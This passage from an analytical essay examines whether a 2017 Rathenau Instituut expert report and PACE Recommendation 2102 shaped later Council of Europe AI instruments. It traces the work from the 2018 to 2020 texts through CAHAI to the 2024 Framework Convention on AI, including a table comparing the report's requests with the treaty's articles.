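One reason was that people in care would rarely use the right. Asserting a right takes money and emotional strength, even for "the most courageous and able-bodied individuals", so for vulnerable people it would probably be only symbolic. Another reason was cost. Human contact is expensive, and saving money is a major reason for replacing carers with machines. If the law exposed those who pay for care to human rights claims, they "might simply refuse to provide any services at all".

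These two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if people in care never claim the right, those who pay for care have little to fear from it. Yeung could reply that a few cases brought by relatives or campaigners would frighten funders, but then the right would be more than symbolic. Yeung also gave no example of a funder withdrawing care for this reason, and a public authority already legally obliged to provide care could not simply stop.

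The argument about cost is also stronger against Le Déaut's version of the right than against the original proposal. Le Déaut wanted to introduce a new right, and Yeung cited the memorandum for it, but van Est and Gerritsen had formally asked only for clarification of the right to family life. Clarification would interpret an obligation states already have, so it would give funders less reason to withdraw, but it would not make it easier for someone in a nursing home to go to court.

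Yeung's better argument is that the harm is collective. People worry that life in general will become less human as machines take over more tasks, and this can happen gradually without anyone having a strong individual claim. Van Est and Gerritsen similarly feared "social deskilling", but proposed an individual right as the remedy. Staffing standards or inspections might address this harm better than a right that residents have to enforce themselves.

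Few readers of the published study would know about this disagreement, because Yeung removed the appendix on new rights from the final version and left a brief remark that a right to meaningful human contact "has its attractions" but might not address the fear of dehumanisation. The study does recommend considering stronger ways to bring collective complaints, which would partly answer the objection that vulnerable people cannot assert rights alone.

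### The instruments of 2018 to 2020

Between 2018 and April 2020 the Council of Europe produced five instruments that overlap with what van Est and Gerritsen wanted. The overlap is weak evidence of influence, because many people were worried about the same technologies. A reference to Recommendation 2102 in a preamble would not be much stronger evidence, as the history of the Oviedo Convention shows. It is more useful to ask whether the drafters could have used the expert report and whether they had other reasons to write what they did.

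Governments finally agreed on the modernised Convention 108 in 2018. Besides the rights the data protection bureau had described, it lets people object to the processing of their data unless there are overriding legitimate grounds for it. This partly matches the Assembly's wish for people to be able to refuse profiling. But the drafting committee had finished its work before the Rathenau Instituut started its research, so the expert report cannot be the source of these provisions. At most, the Assembly added to the pressure on governments to reach agreement.

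**The charter on AI in courts (2018).** The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, a Council of Europe body that works on how courts function, adopted an ethical charter in December 2018. Its five principles cover fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency and fairness, and control by the user. Of all the later texts, the charter comes closest to a specific request in the expert report, which was for minimum norms for courts. It gives European countries a common starting point, as van Est and Gerritsen had hoped, but it does not bind them.

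The case that the report influenced the charter is still weak. The Committee of Ministers did not mention courts in its reply, which therefore gives no sign that it passed the Assembly's request on. There were also other reasons to write the charter. Courts in the United States were already using software to help with custody and sentencing decisions, and critics alleged that it was biased against black defendants.

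In January 2019 the committee of Convention 108 issued guidelines for developers, manufacturers, service providers and policymakers on applying data protection principles to AI. The guidelines have at least a documented connection with Recommendation 2102, because the committee's bureau had announced its plan to work on AI in its comments on the recommendation. The committee might well have done this work anyway, since it had already issued guidelines on big data. Van Est and Gerritsen also thought existing law was relatively strong on data protection.

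**The declaration on algorithmic manipulation (2019).** On 13 February 2019 the Committee of Ministers adopted a declaration warning that personalised persuasion by algorithms could affect people's ability to form opinions and make decisions independently. It encouraged governments to consider protection beyond existing rules on personal data and to promote public debate about where acceptable persuasion ends. "Human rights in the robot age" had made a very similar argument, that the gap in the law concerned influence over people more than their data. But the Committee would have known about the problem without the report, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal had made it famous in 2018. That scandal involved allegations that millions of Facebook profiles had been illegally collected to target voters with political messages.

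**The recommendation on algorithmic systems (2020).** In April 2020 the Committee of Ministers adopted guidelines for governments and companies on assessing the human rights effects of algorithmic systems, making the systems more transparent and giving people ways to challenge their results. MSI-AUT prepared the draft. In November 2019 Jan Kleijssen, the Council of Europe's director for the information society, introduced the draft and Yeung's study together as background to a session at the Internet Governance Forum, according to Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs* (2019). Yeung's study, which was MSI-AUT's own, quoted van Est and Gerritsen. They may therefore have influenced the recommendation, but this evidence does not connect them to any particular provision.

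Of the five, only the modernised Convention 108 is a treaty. But in June 2019 Kleijssen told a conference that foreign ministers had recently instructed the Council of Europe to start work on a binding instrument on AI, according to the transcript in EuroDIG's *Emerging technologies and human rights* (2019). That September the Committee of Ministers set up CAHAI to examine whether such an instrument was feasible.

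## From CAHAI to the 2024 treaty: what the record and the text show

The Committee of Ministers gave CAHAI a limited mandate on 11 September 2019. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Progress Report* (2020), CAHAI had to consult widely and examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The framework would be based on the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The report's summary of the mandate does not mention Recommendation 2102 or any other Assembly text.

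### From feasibility study to treaty

CAHAI first met in November 2019 and adopted its feasibility study on 17 December 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020). The study concluded that existing rules did not adequately protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law against the risks of AI, and that a new legal framework was necessary, according to a guide for general readers by Leslie, Burr and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (2021). The study's contents list, published by the Council of Europe, includes a section on the Assembly's work. But the study covers the whole organisation's work on AI, including its work on youth and local government, so the Assembly's inclusion is not much evidence of influence.

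By then the Assembly had asked for a treaty. In October 2020 it adopted resolutions and recommendations, based on seven reports, on subjects such as policing, health care, discrimination and self-driving cars. In Recommendation 2181, it called for a binding instrument, "possibly in the form of a convention", that would cover the whole life cycle of AI systems and apply to everyone involved. Van Est and Gerritsen had wanted the Assembly to make such a call in 2017. By the time it did, governments had been studying the idea through CAHAI for thirteen months. The Assembly had similarly backed the Oviedo Convention after governments began to consider it.

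CAHAI ended its work in December 2021 with a paper on what a legal framework could contain. *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* reports that CAHAI suggested classifying AI systems as low, high or unacceptable risk. The Committee of Ministers then told CAHAI's successor, CAI, to write a framework convention.

CAI held ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. Eleven states outside the Council of Europe took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan, and the European Commission represented the EU. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), 68 representatives of civil society and industry were observers.

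The Assembly had little power in the negotiations. Its representative, the Icelandic parliamentarian Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, could comment on drafts and attend plenary meetings, but only potential parties to the treaty could join the drafting group. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) complained that the group settled some of the main compromises too late for anyone else to debate them properly.

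In April 2024 the Assembly's legal affairs committee proposed eleven amendments in a draft opinion that Ævarsdóttir had prepared. The amendments would have added, among other things, human review of AI decisions, protection for whistleblowers and a reference to free elections. Comparing the signed treaty with the final draft, which the Council of Europe (2024) had published in March, shows that governments accepted none of these three.

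The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU, as of 23 October 2026, so the treaty was not yet in force. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. No EU member state, including the Netherlands, had signed separately.

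### What the official record credits

The AI treaty's preamble cites no Assembly text, unlike the Oviedo Convention's. It refers to general human rights treaties and, for privacy, to Convention 108. The Oviedo Convention appears only in the explanatory report, in a long list of human rights treaties that the negotiating states may have joined.

The explanatory report also lists the AI policies that negotiators took into account, including the Committee of Ministers' 2019 declaration on manipulation and its 2020 recommendation on algorithmic systems, principles from the OECD, UNESCO and the G7, and the EU's AI Act. The list also includes the Assembly's work, but the texts that a footnote cites "in particular" all date from 2020. The explanatory report does not mention Recommendation 2102, the Rathenau Instituut, van Est or Gerritsen.

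Ævarsdóttir had more reason to mention Recommendation 2102, because her report has a chapter on the Assembly's previous work on AI. The chapter covers each of the 2020 texts and a 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, but the report's main text never mentions Recommendation 2102. By 2024, even the Assembly's own representative in the negotiations described the history as if it began in October 2020.

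The Assembly as a whole received some credit. When the Committee of Ministers asked for the Assembly's opinion in March 2024, the Committee's secretary thanked it for its "initiatives and constructive role so far", according to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024). This was a courtesy in a covering letter, and the secretary didn't specify which initiatives.

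The expert report has one indirect link to the treaty, through Yeung's study for MSI-AUT and the 2020 recommendation on algorithmic systems, which the negotiators took into account. Each step is documented, but no document shows that a particular idea passed all the way from the report to the treaty.

### Companies, security and defence

Van Est and Gerritsen were largely concerned with companies, and this is where the treaty is weakest. Each state must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). For all other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts", but it can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones.

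States have to declare which option they choose. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Ævarsdóttir called the arrangement "à la carte" and blamed it on some states' refusal to accept equal rules for the public and private sectors. The draft opinion described the arrangement as a significant loophole.

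States do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, though they must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all, so it has no counterpart to the Assembly's 2017 request about combat equipment that uses AI. The negotiators took the defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's 1949 Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit. Ævarsdóttir's committee wanted to delete the exclusion because human rights treaties can apply to military activities, but governments kept it.

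### The treaty compared with the expert report

The table sets the expert report's formal requests beside the treaty's articles.

| Subject | Van Est and Gerritsen (2017) | Framework Convention (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity and autonomy | Guidelines on engineering methods that respect dignity | Measures to respect both (Article 7) |
| Transparency | No separate request | Adequate transparency and oversight, including identifying AI-generated content (Article 8) |
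| Accountability | Shed light on algorithmic accountability | Accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Article 9) |
| Equality | Shed light on how developers can avoid discrimination | Respect for equality; measures to overcome inequalities (Article 10) |
| Privacy | A stance on mass data processing; stronger principles | Protection of privacy and personal data, including through existing law (Article 11) |
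| Remedies | No request | Effective remedies, and enough information to contest a decision (Article 14) |
| Notice that one is dealing with AI | No request | States "seek to ensure" it where appropriate (Article 15) |
| Risk assessment | No request | Assess and reduce risks; consider whether to ban some uses (Article 16) |
| Courts | Minimum norms for using AI | Protect judicial independence and access to justice (Article 5) |
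| Persuasion | Form an opinion on online experiments and persuasion software | Seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely (Article 5) |
| Liability | Guidelines on dividing it | No rule on dividing it |
| Property | Guidance on the limits of ownership | Nothing |
| Google and Facebook | Clarify their role as editors; blueprint for their algorithms | No specific duties; fair access to public debate (Article 5) |
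| Being measured, analysed or coached | Clarify whether privacy covers this | No such right |
| Human contact | Clarify whether family life covers this | No such right |

Neither proposed right is in the treaty. The negotiators ruled out new rights in principle, and according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, no provision "is intended to create new human rights". The treaty is meant to make existing obligations effective where AI is involved. Van Est and Gerritsen formally asked for clarification of the rights to privacy and family life. The negotiators' position does not completely exclude such clarification, but the treaty does not provide it.

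The commentary on autonomy in the explanatory report comes closest to the right to not be measured, analysed or coached. It says that people should have control over the use and effects of AI in their lives, and it refers to AI's capacity for "imitation and manipulation". Someone who does not want to be tracked could find some support there. But the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and Article 7 only requires "measures to respect" autonomy.

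On human contact, the commentary warns against dehumanising people and against giving AI human traits in a way that interferes with dignity. Van Est and Gerritsen had the same worries about care robots. But the treaty does not guarantee anyone a human carer, and its article on vulnerable groups covers children and people with disabilities but does not mention older people. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI may not help in a nursing home either, because the explanatory report makes an exception where this is obvious from the context, and a confused resident may not realise what is obvious to a visitor.

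Ævarsdóttir regretted the lack of new rights. She thought the negotiators could have derived some from dignity, autonomy and private life and adapted them to AI. Van Est and Gerritsen had built their two rights in much the same way. But her examples were "neurorights", such as mental privacy and cognitive liberty, which the Assembly had discussed in 2020 in relation to devices that link brains to computers. They did not include the right to meaningful human contact, which the Assembly had supported in a narrower form in 2017.

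The explanatory report covers liability a little better than property. It calls for "clear lines of responsibility" and mentions civil and criminal liability as possible tools, but it leaves each state to choose among them and to settle the harder question of how to divide liability. The closest passage on property notes that transparency could help copyright holders enforce their rights, which has little to do with whether a manufacturer may alter a device it has already sold.

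The treaty also has no counterpart to Article 2 of the Oviedo Convention, on the primacy of the human being. That article was one of van Est and Gerritsen's reasons for choosing the convention as a model. According to the explanatory report, each state decides how to balance competing interests in each field. The negotiators' instructions also required a treaty "conducive to innovation". The two treaties are more alike in form, since both set out general principles that later instruments can develop. But the Council of Europe had used that form before 2017, so the negotiators did not need to get it from the expert report.

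### What the similarities can show

Most of the overlap in the table concerns broad principles such as dignity, equality and privacy. Many organisations were already promoting these when CAHAI started work, as van Est's own later writing shows. De Jong, Kool and van Est (2019) reviewed ethics codes from companies, professional associations and EU advisers in *This is how we put AI into practice based on European values*, an essay for a Dutch digital summit that March. They found that the codes overlapped, with "central European values" at their core. These values could therefore have reached the treaty from many sources other than the 2017 report.

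The essay also shows what van Est still wanted two years after the expert report. De Jong and colleagues cited the report, again compared AI with bioethics, and argued that legislation was needed as well as ethics codes. The essay appeared six months before CAHAI's creation, so it is not evidence of what van Est thought of the treaty.

Shared wording, as in the "mini debates" passage of Le Déaut's memorandum, or an unusual shared idea would be better evidence of influence. The closest parallel in the treaty is a line in the preamble about surveillance and censorship that "erode privacy and individual autonomy". Van Est and Gerritsen also wrote about the erosion of privacy, but the phrase is common, and the treaty's line is about governments using AI for repression.

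The same test does reveal borrowing from other sources. The treaty's definition of AI comes from the OECD's revised definition of November 2023, according to its explanatory report. In its commentary on human oversight, the explanatory report also recommends "operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The full sentence is almost identical to one in recital 73 of the EU's AI Act, which is a much more likely source than the Assembly's similar demand in 2017 that every machine remain under human control.

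The expert report may have influenced the treaty even without similar wording. Yeung credited some of the report's ideas to the Assembly, and a negotiator could likewise have picked up an idea without knowing it came from the report. Diplomats also rewrite texts until every state can accept them, which removes distinctive phrases. Influence of this kind may leave no trace after seven years, but without a trace there is no good reason to assume it.

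### Other explanations for the treaty

In October 2017 the Committee of Ministers answered the Assembly mainly by describing existing work. In May 2019 foreign ministers asked for an examination of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. In June Jan Kleijssen, then a Council of Europe director, described the ministers as having ordered work to start on a binding instrument. Their request was weaker than that, but it went further than the 2017 reply. The expert report was already public when the Committee gave that reply, so something else probably changed the ministers' minds.

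Finland is a good candidate. It chaired the Committee of Ministers from November 2018 to May 2019 and hosted a Council of Europe conference on AI in Helsinki in February. The foreign ministers met there in May. These events fit the timing much better than a 2017 report does, although a conference can also publicise a decision that officials already favour.

The treaty's content matches the advice of the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights more closely than it matches the 2017 report. In May 2019 the Commissioner, Dunja Mijatović, published ten recommendations on AI, including human rights impact assessments, public consultation, independent oversight, remedies and AI literacy. The treaty has an article on each of these five, and none of them was among van Est and Gerritsen's eleven requests. But governments did not include in the treaty a right to human review of automated decisions,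 which the Commissioner's office was still asking for in March 2024.

The explanatory report lists formal instruments and political declarations as influences on the treaty. It omits Recommendation 2102, but it also omits the Helsinki conference and the Commissioner, so the omission is weaker evidence against the recommendation's influence than it first appears. However, Recommendation 2102 was a formal text, and the list includes the Assembly's later formal texts.

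The OECD and the EU have the strongest documented influence on the treaty's wording, but they explain the decision to begin work on it less well. The OECD adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019, after the foreign ministers' meeting, and the European Commission did not propose the AI Act until 2021. Both mattered more once treaty negotiations were under way, when the EU was also negotiating its own law and had an obvious interest in keeping it compatible with the treaty.

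The Council of Europe has also often responded to new technology with treaties. Ævarsdóttir compared the AI treaty with Convention 108 and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, both of which are open to countries outside Europe. Kleijssen, by then retired from the organisation, made the same comparison when he argued that the treaty's follow-up body could strengthen a text he found disappointing. This pattern makes the expert report's main recommendation less distinctive, and Van Est and Gerritsen drew on it when they cited the Oviedo Convention as a precedent. The pattern does not explain why governments acted in 2019.
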